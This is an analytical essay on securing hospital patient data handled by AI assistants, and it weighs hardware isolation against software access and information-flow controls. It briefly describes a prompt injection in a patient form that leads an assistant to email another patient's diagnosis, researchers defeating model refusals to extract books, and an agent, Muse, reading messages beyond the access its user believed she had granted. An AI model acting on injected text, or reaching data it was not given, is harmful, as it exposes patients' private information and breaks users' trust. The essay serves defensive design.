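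| Runs code under the AI's account | A stolen token, a missing check or an account with too many rights | A flaw in the operating system, or a memory fault as in GPUBreach | Nothing more, if the code runs inside the protected area and the note is there; otherwise a flaw in the chip or its firmware | Removable media, or a receiver close to the machine |
| Administers the host | An edit to the roles | An edit to the page tables | A flaw such as Milan's, or a mistake in the customer's rules for releasing keys | Someone or something to carry the note across |
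| Has physical access | A copy of an unencrypted disk | Instruments that read the unencrypted memory | A memory probe and control of the host's kernel, as in TEE.fail | A cable or a USB drive |

Hardware still helps most against the host's administrator and least against someone who supplies text to the AI, although an air gap makes it harder for that person to get the reply out of the system. Its advantage against code running under the AI's account is smaller than its designers intended, because attackers have broken both roles and memory protection using only software.

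No barrier is best in every row. An air gap is probably the hardest for an administrator in another city to cross, but someone already in the server room may need only a USB drive. The table doesn't show how likely each attack is, and nobody seems to have measured that for all four barriers on a common scale.

### Isolation and verifiability

Much of what advocates credit to hardware seems to come from isolation and verifiability. A check is isolated if the agent's software has no way to change it, and verifiable if someone can confirm that it works as intended. A cut cable has both properties, since no program can restore it and anyone can see that it is cut. A small program that has been proven correct and runs on a separate computer can come close to both, while a complicated chip with secret firmware may be isolated but almost impossible for its customers to verify.

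The word "hardware" can easily obscure this distinction, as it does with NVIDIA's Sentry, a companion to OpenShell. NVIDIA (2026) says Sentry uses "an isolated hardware security layer" to govern agents' requests. Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries* reports that it can check an agent's identity and control its access to data and tools. According to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026), Sentry runs NVIDIA's DOCA software on a BlueField-4, which sits between the agent and its model in one of the company's designs.

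Sentry is therefore a software check on a separate processor. This is sensible because an agent that takes over its own machine doesn't automatically control the BlueField-4. But the protection comes from the separation, and Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA* points out that the result still depends on how the operator sets the rules and whether the system detects bad behaviour. It also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that controls them.

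*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) emphasizes verifiability more. Its system is for regulators who want to test an AI agent without trusting its developer. Before the agent acts, a reference monitor compares the action with a list of what the task permits. The monitor runs in a trusted execution environment and records its decisions, so several regulators can check the record independently. The regulators must still trust Intel and NVIDIA, and the design does not cover physical attacks.

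KNOX checks tool calls against fixed lists, but it uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law. Attestation can prove that the approved model made the judgement but not that the judgement was right, so the hardware protects the most fallible part of the system without making it more reliable.

Isolation and verifiability can also conflict. Petrie and Aarne observe that spreading their hardware throughout a chip would make it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing the circuits to look for hidden changes in his security blocks. Although hardware is easier to isolate, software is easier to verify in many cases, because an auditor who has the source code can often rebuild the program and compare the result with the copy in use.

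Both sides accept that a barrier works only if its assumptions hold. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of software methods, lists the assumptions behind each method's guarantees. Ma and colleagues do the same for several kinds of defence and conclude that each relies on its own assumptions about whom to trust. The most useful question for a hospital is therefore whether the likely attacker controls something the barrier depends on.

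If the likely attacker is an agent, a separate server with a small permission program may be enough. If the attacker is an administrator who manages both the agent's machine and that server, the separation does little, because he can edit the permissions on either. An encrypted processor whose keys the hospital controls, or the lack of a connection, can still stop him as long as he works remotely.

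## What a hardware barrier cannot tell apart

An encrypted processor can keep a remote administrator from reading the notes, but it decrypts every patient's notes for the assistant in the same way. Hardware compares addresses, keys and ports, and does not check the patient, purpose or consent that a hospital's policy depends on.

| Barrier | What the hardware checks | A rule it can't apply by itself |
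|---|---|---|
| Page table | A page number and an operation | Only this patient's own nurse may read the note |
| Encrypted processor | A key and a fingerprint of the software | Staff may use the note for treatment but not for research |
| Data diode | Nothing, since light can travel only one way | Results may enter unless the patient refused consent |

Before hardware can enforce a rule, a program has to translate it into addresses or keys, and some rules can't be expressed that way. A nurse might read the same note on Monday to treat the patient and on Tuesday to pick candidates for a drug trial. Her identity, the address and the key are the same both times, so a circuit that compares them can't allow one use and block the other.

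### Who may read, and where the content may go

Access control governs who may read an object, while information flow control governs where the content may go after that. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) showed why access control alone is not enough. In his example, a customer runs a program, the "service", that somebody else owns. The customer gives the service only the data it needs, and the system blocks all other access, but the service can still pass that data to its owner, usually without leaving any sign. Preventing this is the confinement problem. If the hospital hires an AI company's assistant, the hospital is the customer and the company is the owner.

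Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- **Storage.** The service writes the data somewhere that its owner can read later.
- **Legitimate channels.** The owner has to receive a bill, and the service can encode data in the amount. A strict format could limit this leak to a few bits or tens of bits. An AI company that charges by the amount of text processed receives a number like this for every session.
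- **Covert channels.** The service varies how hard it works the machine, and another program notices the machine slowing down.

His first rule was that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next. Forbidding it from calling any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he thought this impractical. His looser rule allows such calls if the customer trusts the other program or the system confines it too. For an AI agent, this rule would apply to every tool it uses.

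The customer must also determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This can work for a bill, which the customer can calculate from published prices, but not for a written answer that leaves the hospital, because the hospital would need to know the right text in advance.

A list of leaks doesn't define what it means for a system to have none. Purdue University's *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* makes a similar criticism of the Bell-LaPadula model, a set of access rules for military secrets. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer gave a definition in 1982 and called it noninterference. As SRI summarises it, one part of a system doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later observes.

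For the hospital, let $D$ be all the records, $D_u$ the part that nurse $u$ may read, and $out_u(D)$ everything she sees on her screen. Noninterference requires that for any two sets of records $D$ and $D'$,

$$D_u = D'_u \ \Rightarrow\ out_u(D) = out_u(D')$$

Changing a note that she may not read must never change what appears on her screen. If the assistant chooses words at random, changing the note must not change their probabilities. An access check only establishes that she didn't open the forbidden note. Four cases from the hospital show how much the two tests can differ.

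### Two patients on one page

If a short note takes 256 bytes, 16 notes fit on one 4,096-byte page, and the page table gives them all the same permissions. The hospital could put each note on its own page, which would take 16 times the memory, or use CHERI's byte-level bounds. Either way, a program has to record where each note begins and ends.

No access boundary can separate information about two people when a single sentence describes both. A ward A patient's note might say that her sister, now on ward B, has the same inherited condition. The sentence is useful for treating the patient, but it also discloses her sister's diagnosis. If the ward A nurse may not learn about the sister, someone has to rewrite the sentence before the nurse reads it.

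### An authorized assistant misled by a record

A prompt injection in one patient's online form can make the assistant email another patient's diagnosis to a stranger, and every access check will pass. Information flow control also checks, before the email is sent, whether content from the second patient's record may go to that recipient. Software that had labelled the message with the second patient's name could block it.

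If the assistant replies only to the nurse and she may read both records, the label doesn't stop the form from making the assistant tell her the wrong dose. Noninterference can also work in this direction, by requiring that the patient's text never influence the dose. But a strict version would stop the assistant from considering an allergy the patient mentions in the form.

### Statistics that reveal a diagnosis

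Suppose the nurse may not read ward B's notes but may ask for totals. She asks how many patients on the ward have HIV, and the answer is six. She then asks how many patients aged 80 or under have it, and the answer is five. If she knows that the ward has only one patient over 80, she can work out that this patient has HIV.

Both totals would pass a rule that hides any count below five. At the hardware level, they are two small numbers leaving by a permitted route, and a bandwidth limit would not stop a one-bit secret from leaking. Noninterference would block both answers, but only because it blocks every statistic that depends on records she may not read. A hospital that wants statistics therefore has to permit some information flow and decide how much.

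Differential privacy is one way to set that amount. A program $M$ adds random noise to each answer, so that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer $s$ by at most a fixed factor:

$$\Pr[M(D) = s] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') = s]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is about 1.1. The answers become less accurate, and each additional question weakens the protection. Hardware can ensure that only this program reads the records, but people still have to choose $\varepsilon$.

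### Notes that shape the weights

The hardest case arises if the hospital trains its assistant on last year's notes. Training repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts a note and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the simplest version, with step size $\eta$ and prediction error $\ell$, the weights after $N$ notes are

$$w_N = w_0 - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \ell(w_{i-1}, x_i)$$

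The computer keeps only the total change to each weight. One patient's note $x_i$ may have changed almost every weight, and thousands of other notes changed those weights too. No one can simply subtract her note's contribution later, because each training step also depended on the steps before it.

A diagnosis that a model learned in training has no memory address of its own, so a page table can only give a program access to all of the model or none of it. A processor that encrypts its memory hides the weights from the host's administrator but still uses them to answer every user. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that separating privileged knowledge from general ability in the weights is nearly impossible without degrading the model.

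A trained model is also a program with memory, which Lampson's first rule forbids. It fails noninterference too, because changing a ward B note changes the model's weights, which at least slightly changes the probabilities of the words in a ward A nurse's answer. A tiny influence may disclose nothing, so the practical concern is how much of the training data someone can recover.

### How much comes back out

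Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, measured this on real records. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of US family practices, without removing names. They then had the model write notes about particular patients, giving it different amounts of information about each. They counted text as copied when at least 30 tokens in a row matched that patient's notes.

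When prompted with public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, the model copied very little training text and revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt contained the patient's name, date of birth, last visit date, provider and practice location, the model copied training text in 95.9% of its outputs, drawing on an average of 2.81 of the patient's notes. The outputs also distinguished patients who had a diagnosis from similar patients who didn't, scoring 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

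Billing staff often have all five of those details. The hospital's access matrix denies its billing clerk access to clinical notes, but a clerk who could query such a model might learn a diagnosis without any permission check failing.

These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, and 36% of the copied tokens were standard template text. But the problem occurs in other models too. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports 3,192 instances of protected health information in 10,000 outputs from a version of Llama 3 8B trained on patient notes. The researchers checked each instance by hand against the source notes.

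Commercial models with safeguards can also leak training text. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover copyrighted books from four such models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to defeat a refusal? |
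|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | no |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results do not rank them, and newer models have since replaced all four. Most of the experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% of the text or less. A famous book probably also appears many times in the training data, and models memorize repeated text more readily. Clinical notes also contain repeated text, because staff often copy from one visit's note into the next.

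### Removing one patient from a model

If a patient withdraws her consent, the hospital can delete her notes from a database immediately. The sure way to remove them from a model is to retrain it without them. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same effect with less computation by adjusting the existing weights.

*AMNESIA* (Davoudi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B on 8,820 de-identified patient notes, then tested four methods for unlearning 5% to 25% of the patients. It scored forgetting and remaining usefulness from 0 to 1. On factual questions, RMU and SimNPO kept usefulness above 0.9 but scored below 0.15 for forgetting. KL-Min scored above 0.9 for forgetting because the model had started repeating tokens, which made it useless. GradDiff balanced forgetting and usefulness reasonably well for up to 15% of the patients but ruined the model at 20%.

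When the forgotten patients all had the same disease, KL-Min and GradDiff made the models forget well, but usefulness was only about 0.4 to 0.7. Davoudi and colleagues conclude that removing some patients weakens the model's knowledge of others with the same condition. They also found signs that the models had forgotten particular questions more than the notes those questions were based on, so a differently worded question could still bring out the information. Their smallest test removed 441 patients at once, so a hospital that removes one at a time might see less damage.

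Compressing the model can undo the forgetting. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values to save memory. If unlearning changes a weight $w$ by a small amount $\delta$, rounding $Q$ often gives the same result as before:

$$Q(w + \delta) = Q(w)$$

*QUAIL* (2026) found that more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value before and after unlearning with standard methods. For one model with eight billion weights, *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) puts the changes from unlearning at about 0.000001 and the gap between allowed values at about 0.00084. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that, in a test using news articles, unlearned models kept on average 13% of the original model's knowledge of the removed articles before 4-bit rounding and 54% after.

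Better methods may solve this problem. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised the score for remembered knowledge by 9.43 points on news articles, to 28.80, and lowered it by 5.42 points on books. But Khan and Sohel tested seven methods in *DurableUn* (2026), and none combined strong forgetting, a useful model and resistance to 4-bit rounding. Rounding to 8 bits did no harm. A hospital should therefore test for forgotten data in the compressed version it will run.

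Other attacks don't depend on compression. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly forgotten private information in most of the settings it tested. Even full retraining can leak information if the attacker also has the old model, because the difference between the two models hints at what the developer removed. In a test on synthetic patient records, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) extracted nothing from the retrained model alone, but the success rate was 14% with the old model alone and 21% with both. So the hospital would also have to destroy the old versions, which it can't do once someone outside has a copy.

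### A separate model for each clearance level

The hospital could train a separate model for each ward, so that data from different wards never mixes in the same weights. Hardware can then enforce the separation again, because each model has its own addresses and can have its own key or machine. But each model would learn from less data.

In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) measured this drawback, using recipe types and individual films as stand-ins for access levels. The table gives each model's perplexity on new text from the levels it was trained on. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

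| Training | Recipes | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| One model on everything | 15.61 | 41.55 |
| A separate model for each level | 27.87 | 54.18 |
| DOMBA | 16.85 | 42.48 |

The base model was from 2018 and had only 117 million weights. A modern model has learned far more before this training begins, so it would probably lose less.

DOMBA, their own method, recovers most of the loss. It splits the access levels into two halves and trains a model on each, then trains further so that both models know what the current user may read. If $r_1(t)$ and $r_2(t)$ are the two models' adjusted probabilities for the next token $t$, the system chooses tokens with probability

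$$p(t) \propto \min(r_1(t),\, r_2(t))$$

A secret that only one model has seen therefore stays unlikely. This holds only if the halves share no secrets. When a patient moves from ward A to ward B, her diagnosis ends up in both wards' records, so the hospital might have to put many of its wards in the same half.

DOMBA also reduces leaks but does not eliminate them. An attack that tried to identify secrets scored 0.54 against DOMBA on recipes and 0.62 on films, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Against one ordinary model, it scored 0.81 and 0.83. Segal and colleagues also considered training with differential privacy, but it works best when a secret appears in only a few records. Using differential privacy to protect a large group of documents on one topic makes the model too weak to be practical.

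### Permissioned language models

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the main model unchanged. In *Permissioned LLMs* (2025), Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues train a separate adapter for each "security domain", a group of records that require the same credentials. Software around the model authenticates the user and works out which domains she may access. They define the access control as correct if the model answers her using only the adapters for those domains and the weights that everyone shares, and they prove that their designs meet this definition.

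The difficulty comes when one person needs data from more than one domain, such as a nurse who works on two wards. Researchers tested three designs for this case, measuring how much more often the model gave exactly the right answer with the right adapters than with the wrong ones. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B and short factual questions from two domains.

| Design | How it combines domains | Accuracy gap | Main cost |
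|---|---|---|---|
| Activate | Runs both adapters and averages their effects | 0.20 | Performance collapses beyond two domains |
| Merge | Combines the trained adapters into one | 0.18 | Quality falls as more adapters join |
| Union | Trains a new adapter on both domains' data | 0.59 | Up to $2^n$ adapters for $n$ domains |

Union could need 4,095 adapters for 12 wards, though Jayaraman and colleagues expect organisations to use far fewer combinations. *AC-LoRA*, a related system, chooses among permitted adapters by relevance to the question and merges the responses if it uses more than one.

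If the hospital trains a separate adapter on each ward's data, what the model learns from that data is stored in a known place. The hospital could keep ward B's adapter in separate memory or encrypt it with a separate key, and if a patient there withdrew consent, it could retrain that adapter without changing the main model. But all of ward B's patients share the adapter, so a hardware barrier around it can't enforce a rule that a nurse may see only her own patients. The system also relies on ordinary software to identify the nurse and select the right adapter.

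Training one model on all the data and teaching it to refuse improper requests would be cheaper, but the model would then be the final check. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a test in which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to apply several interacting access rules.

### Retrieval instead of training

The hospital could also keep patient notes out of training and fetch them through a permission filter when needed. Each note then keeps its own permissions, and a deletion takes effect at the next search if no cached copies remain. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* requires every participant to have permission to read the documents. Fetching the notes makes this rule easier to meet, because it covers only the current conversation and not a whole training set.

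The hospital loses some of the benefits of training if it relies on retrieval alone. Segal and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that retrieval alone may not teach a model a new writing style or specialised vocabulary. The hospital could partly make up for this by training the model on its clinical guidelines, which all staff may read, and retrieving only the patients' notes.

The mixing still happens, but on a smaller scale. Once several notes are in the model's input, no memory boundary separates their effects on the answer. The system can remove this mixture by clearing the input and every cache after each session, which would satisfy Lampson's rule against memory, but it can't clear training data from a model's weights in the same way.

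### Hardware that carries labels with data

Researchers have built experimental processors that store a label with each piece of data. When an instruction combines two values, a circuit gives the result both of their labels:

$$L(x + y) = L(x) \cup L(y)$$

A check at the network port can then refuse to send anything with a ward B label. This is the closest that hardware comes to enforcing an information flow policy. The label follows the data into caches and temporary copies, where permissions on the original file might not apply. CHERI's tag, by contrast, shows whether a pointer is genuine, not whose data it points to.

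A language model makes such labels much less useful. Each layer of the model computes values of roughly the form $y_j = \sum_i w_{ji} x_i$, so the label of each result is

$$L(y_j) = \bigcup_i \big( L(w_{ji}) \cup L(x_i) \big)$$

If the hospital trains the model on every patient's notes and labels the weights to match, every answer carries every patient's label, so no nurse may read any answer. If the hospital removes the labels from the weights, nurses can use the assistant again, but the hardware no longer tracks what the model learned in training.

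Labels work better with retrieval. An answer based on three notes would carry those notes' labels, so the system could let the nurse read it but stop her from forwarding it to a porter. Ordinary software could assign the same labels using the list of retrieved notes. The hardware would mainly help if an attacker took over that software.

Labels also miss information that a program reveals through a choice. For example, a program can print 1 if a patient has HIV and 0 if she doesn't, without ever copying a labelled value into its output. The hardware can label everything that depends on the choice, but the labels then spread even further. The hospital also has to remove labels whenever it publishes a permitted statistic or sends a discharge letter to a patient's family doctor. The circuit can allow only one program to remove them, but that program, or a person, has to judge whether the text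 is safe to release.

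## Costs, repair and the division of work in deployed AI systems

A hospital that buys encrypted processors still needs its permission software, because a program or a person has to judge when a labelled note may leave the hospital. The hardware also slows the model down and can take much longer to repair than software, which affects which decisions are worth giving to the hardware.

### What encrypted execution costs in speed

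Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows a server with eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload twice, once in an Intel TDX virtual machine with the GPUs' confidential mode on and once without either. The disks, model files and GPUs stayed the same, so encryption should account for most of any difference.

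When a model answered questions on a well-configured system, encryption reduced throughput, the amount of text the system produces per second, by about 1% to 3%. With stock software, the loss was 30% to 40%. The loss for training on eight GPUs was 10% to 13%, excluding a run with 8-bit numbers in which each training step took 24% longer. The table shows how the loss varies with the setup, but its rows come from several models, so they don't isolate individual causes.

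| Setup for answering questions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|
| Eight GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | about 3% |
| Four GPUs, answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| One GPU, answers of 256 tokens, modified software | none measurable |
| One GPU, software as shipped | 34% to 39% |

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company that benefits if customers believe the performance loss is small. They published the high figures too and explained what caused them. But to get the best single-GPU results, they had to build changes that standard software for running language models didn't yet include. They note that NVIDIA also reports a loss in the low single digits, though NVIDIA has an interest in a low figure because it sells the chips.

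A second benchmark is less encouraging. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested one GPU of the previous generation and found that encryption lengthened users' wait by about 21% for one model and 27% to 30% for another. The first study measured throughput on a different chip, so the two results don't contradict each other. A hospital that installs ordinary software should probably plan for a performance loss in the tens of percent until it has tested its own model.

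### Where the time goes

Encryption hardly affects the GPU's arithmetic. The delay arises when commands or data pass between chips. To produce each token, the main processor sends the GPU a series of commands, and Asad and Grunseid found that each one took about 12 microseconds longer with encryption on. For $n$ commands per token step, the added time is therefore

$$t_{\text{added}} \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

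One model needed about 185 commands per step, which was predicted to add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. Serving more users at once spreads the delay over more work. Software can also record the whole series of commands and send it as a single command. In an artificial test, this reduced an encrypted step from 2.41 times the normal duration to 1.04 times.

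Unmodified software also loses time because encryption makes it wait for each token to travel back from the GPU before it starts the next step. One of the modifications moves that transfer to a separate worker so the GPU can keep working.

Software can't remove the third overhead, which comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs. That traffic is heaviest while the model reads its input, so the overhead is proportionally larger when the answer is short. This is a disadvantage for the hospital, where a nurse who asks when a patient last had a painkiller wants a one-sentence answer. A model small enough to run on one GPU avoids this overhead and may suit a hospital better than a larger model with a slightly more polished style.

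The benchmark didn't cover how long a protected machine takes to start and pass attestation, whether the protection works, or how models perform when spread over several servers. Confidential mode blocks direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so data takes a slower route through the main processor. This slowdown would matter more to a company serving millions of people than to a hospital.

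### How quickly each barrier can change

An administrator can edit a nurse's role in a minute, but the edit may not take effect at once. Suppose access tokens last an hour and the notes server doesn't check for revocation. A nurse who leaves ward A at noon could still read its notes until nearly one o'clock. Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay. Checking for revocation on each request also reduces it, but makes every request depend on one more service.

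Hardware repairs involve more people. The table sets out who has to act and what usually holds them up.

| Change | Who has to act | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse moves wards | The hospital's administrator | Tokens and cached notes from before the move |
| A thief has a token | The hospital's security staff | Services that don't check for revocation |
| Firmware has a flaw | The manufacturer, then the host, then the customer | Any one of the three |
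| A chip's permanent circuits have a flaw | Whoever owns the server | The supply of replacement chips, or a design that doesn't exist yet |

The work in the third row can take months. According to a timeline published by Unmitigated Risk, in 2022 platforms with flaws in Intel's enclaves still passed attestation as trusted months after researchers had disclosed the flaws. The work in the last row can take years, because no update can repair the flaws behind the Milan attack and TEE.fail in chips already sold.

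A customer can stop using flawed firmware before the host installs a fix, but it then loses service until the host does. Suppose the cloud company takes $h$ days to install a firmware fix, and the hospital's key service starts to require the new version $x$ days after the fix appears, where $x \le h$. The hospital then runs on flawed firmware for $x$ days and goes without its assistant for the remaining $h - x$ days. These periods add up to $h$ days, so the total falls only if the cloud company installs the fix sooner.

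Even that choice assumes that the key service rechecks machines already running. The service can't take back a key it has released, so a machine that holds the notes key can keep using it until someone shuts the machine down. If a thief may have copied the key, the hospital has to re-encrypt all its notes under a new one. Doing so doesn't protect encrypted copies that the thief took earlier.

Transparency can also slow repairs. The journal app described in *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) sends work to an encrypted machine in Microsoft's cloud only if every check passes on evidence from the AMD processor, the NVIDIA GPU and the virtual machine's record of what it started. The checks include a minimum firmware version. The accepted values are part of the app's open-source release, so the company can't quietly loosen them, but any tightening takes effect for each user only after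 they install a new release.

### Depending on manufacturers

Schneier points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that trusted execution environments separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. A hospital that uses them no longer has to trust the cloud company's administrators with its data, but it does have to trust the manufacturers of the processor and the GPU. A manufacturer can also withdraw the product. Unmitigated Risk notes that Intel dropped its SGX enclaves from consumer processors in 2021, so developers whose PC programs relied on them had to redesign those programs or tell customers to keep old machines.

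The hospital depends on suppliers for software too, and sometimes this helps. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, its customers didn't have to do anything. A chip manufacturer can't repair every hospital's processors that way, even when it has a fix.

A supplier can also deliver something other than what it promised, or a criminal can alter a component on its way to the data centre, and few customers could tell.

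### Lost tools and tempting shortcuts

Engineers normally find out why a program is slow by timing its parts. NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off the GPU's fine-grained timers and profiling tools because both could reveal protected data. Asad and Grunseid found that one timing function could report negative durations, so software that uses these timings to tune itself can choose bad settings. In one of their early tests, previous runs had left the GPU in a bad state that made a 2% loss look like 16%, so they rebooted before every later measurement.

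If the hospital's assistant slows down, its technicians will have the same difficulty. They could keep a second copy of the assistant with invented notes and no encryption, where all the tools work, but they wouldn't see faults that appear only with encryption on. They could also be tempted to switch encryption off briefly on the real machine, as an engineer might plug a laptop into an isolated network.

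Managers may also be tempted to give up protection for speed. Asad and Grunseid expect most operators to drop confidentiality if keeping it halves their throughput. The cloud companies that left error correction off by default on their graphics cards faced a similar choice.

The nuisance for nurses is being refused access to notes they need. If the assistant won't open the notes of a patient who arrived from ward B ten minutes ago, a nurse might borrow a colleague's login, or photograph the notes and upload them to a public chatbot, where none of the hospital's barriers apply. Permission software can include an emergency override that requires a reason, opens one patient's notes and alerts a reviewer. Staff can't override a physically disconnected link in this way, so the hospital should cut only the links that no emergency would require.

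### Four services and where they draw the line

Large companies have already had to divide these decisions. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. According to Business Standard's *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* (2026), Apple promised that it would use the data only while answering a request, wouldn't store it and couldn't read it. The service ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's buildings until June 2026, when, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026), Apple extended it to Google's cloud.

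Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could use AI on encrypted messages. NVIDIA offers a reference architecture that other companies can follow. Google announced its own service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025 and runs it on its own AI chips. The table covers these three. Google's work for Apple shows more clearly how two companies can divide the work.

| Design | What hardware enforces | What software still decides | What outsiders can check |
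|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's service on Google Cloud | Encrypted memory on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs | When to discard a request, and which programs Apple's devices accept | Published programs, and live machines in a research mode |
| Meta Private Processing | A protected area for the AI's work | Which chats may use AI | A public security audit, and attestation |
| NVIDIA's blueprint | Encrypted memory around each application | When to release keys, and everything the application does | The chips' signed evidence, and the open-source components |

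### Apple's second opinion on every chip

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple doesn't rely on confidential computing alone to protect against attackers with privileged access. Apple includes every component, from firmware to application, in the trusted computing base and promises to let outsiders inspect them. Google Cloud contributes the Intel and NVIDIA hardware, its own Titan security chip and an open-source version of the software beneath the virtual machines.

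Two of Apple's measures address forged attestation. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google hardware in its fleet. It can add entries, but nobody can remove them unnoticed. The TEE.fail researchers had suggested this kind of list. For components that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so one stolen key shouldn't be enough to forge attestation.

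Neither measure stops someone at Google from opening the case of a listed machine. Apple still depends on Google's guards and cameras to prevent that, though the person would probably also have to get past the second manufacturer's evidence.

Ordinary software provides much of the remaining protection, through precautions that an encrypted processor does not need in order to run. A separate process reads each request as it arrives from the network, so a malformed request is less likely to damage the rest of the service. The service frequently restarts the software that many users share. It keeps the keys that prove a machine's identity in another virtual machine, away from outside input.

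Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so users still depend on Apple's judgement, but researchers can inspect the approved software. At the announcement, Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer's preview period. A phone's software also determines what data is sent. Siri can now search a person's emails, messages and photos, and the receiving processor does not determine whether a request needed all of them.

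### What an auditor found at Meta

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) requires the AI features to be optional and describes a control that lets people stop others from using AI on their most sensitive chats. Both are software rules, and the encrypted machine would process a message whether or not its author had agreed.

In May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses Private Processing for conversations with its chatbot. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) explains that ordinary conversations with Meta's AI reach the company's servers in readable form, even when they start in an app known for encryption.

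The security company Trail of Bits examined WhatsApp's version before launch. Its *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports several flaws that undermined the promised privacy, all of which Meta has fixed. The auditors warn that attackers can exploit any input the measurement leaves out and any missing check. The audit is good evidence that outside inspection works. It also suggests that customers of unaudited services should expect similar flaws, since Meta has more security engineers than most companies.

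The ACLU of Oregon, a civil liberties group, says people can trust a design like Meta's only if three promises all hold: data can't be copied off the machine, the software is what the user expects, and the user receives proof of this. The proof has been the weak part recently. In September, an IETF draft still listed Meta's system as vulnerable to relay attacks.

### NVIDIA's blueprint and three parties who distrust each other

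NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* starts from distrust among three parties. The model's owner fears that whoever runs the server will steal the weights, the server's operator fears that the model's software is malicious, and the customer fears that either of them will read its data. A hospital with its own server is both operator and customer.

The blueprint runs each application in its own small virtual machine. The model stays encrypted until an external key service has checked the evidence from the chips, so the hospital's administrators shouldn't be able to read the weights, even though they own the computer. But they have physical access to it, so an attack like TEE.fail is a bigger worry for the model's owner here than in a guarded cloud data centre.

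According to NVIDIA, the blueprint doesn't fix flaws in the application, so a prompt injection would work as before. It also doesn't prevent the operator from switching the application off. Developers still have to secure the network connections between applications and choose safe storage. These exclusions would cover most of the hospital's permission system.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

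The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation, doubts that hardware can reconcile AI with private messaging. End-to-end encryption promises that only the people in a conversation can read it, but when an AI task needs a company's server, the messages have to leave the device in a form the model can read. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether a trusted execution environment solves that problem. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on a person's own device.

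Apple had already answered part of this in June by saying it doesn't rely on such hardware alone. Its ledger and published programs make cheating harder to hide, but users must still trust several companies' chips and engineering instead of a mathematical guarantee. *AI Assistants*, from the newsletter nyudetail, describes the same tension: assistants need people's data both to answer requests and to train better models, while encrypted messaging is meant to keep all of it private.

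The objection seems right for messaging, where the service previously had no access. It is weaker for a hospital, whose staff and servers already have access to the notes. The hospital's realistic alternative to an encrypted cloud machine is often an ordinary one, and the encrypted machine is plainly better.

Portnoy and Klosowski also point out that encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message once it reaches a phone. Reuters reported an example two months later, in November 2026. Meta's AI agent Muse had reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, though she said she had given it no access to other apps. Shivam's *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy* describes later tests in which Muse read the text of notifications on Android and used screenshots and permissions meant for accessibility tools on Macs. The tests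 didn't reproduce the behaviour on an iPhone.

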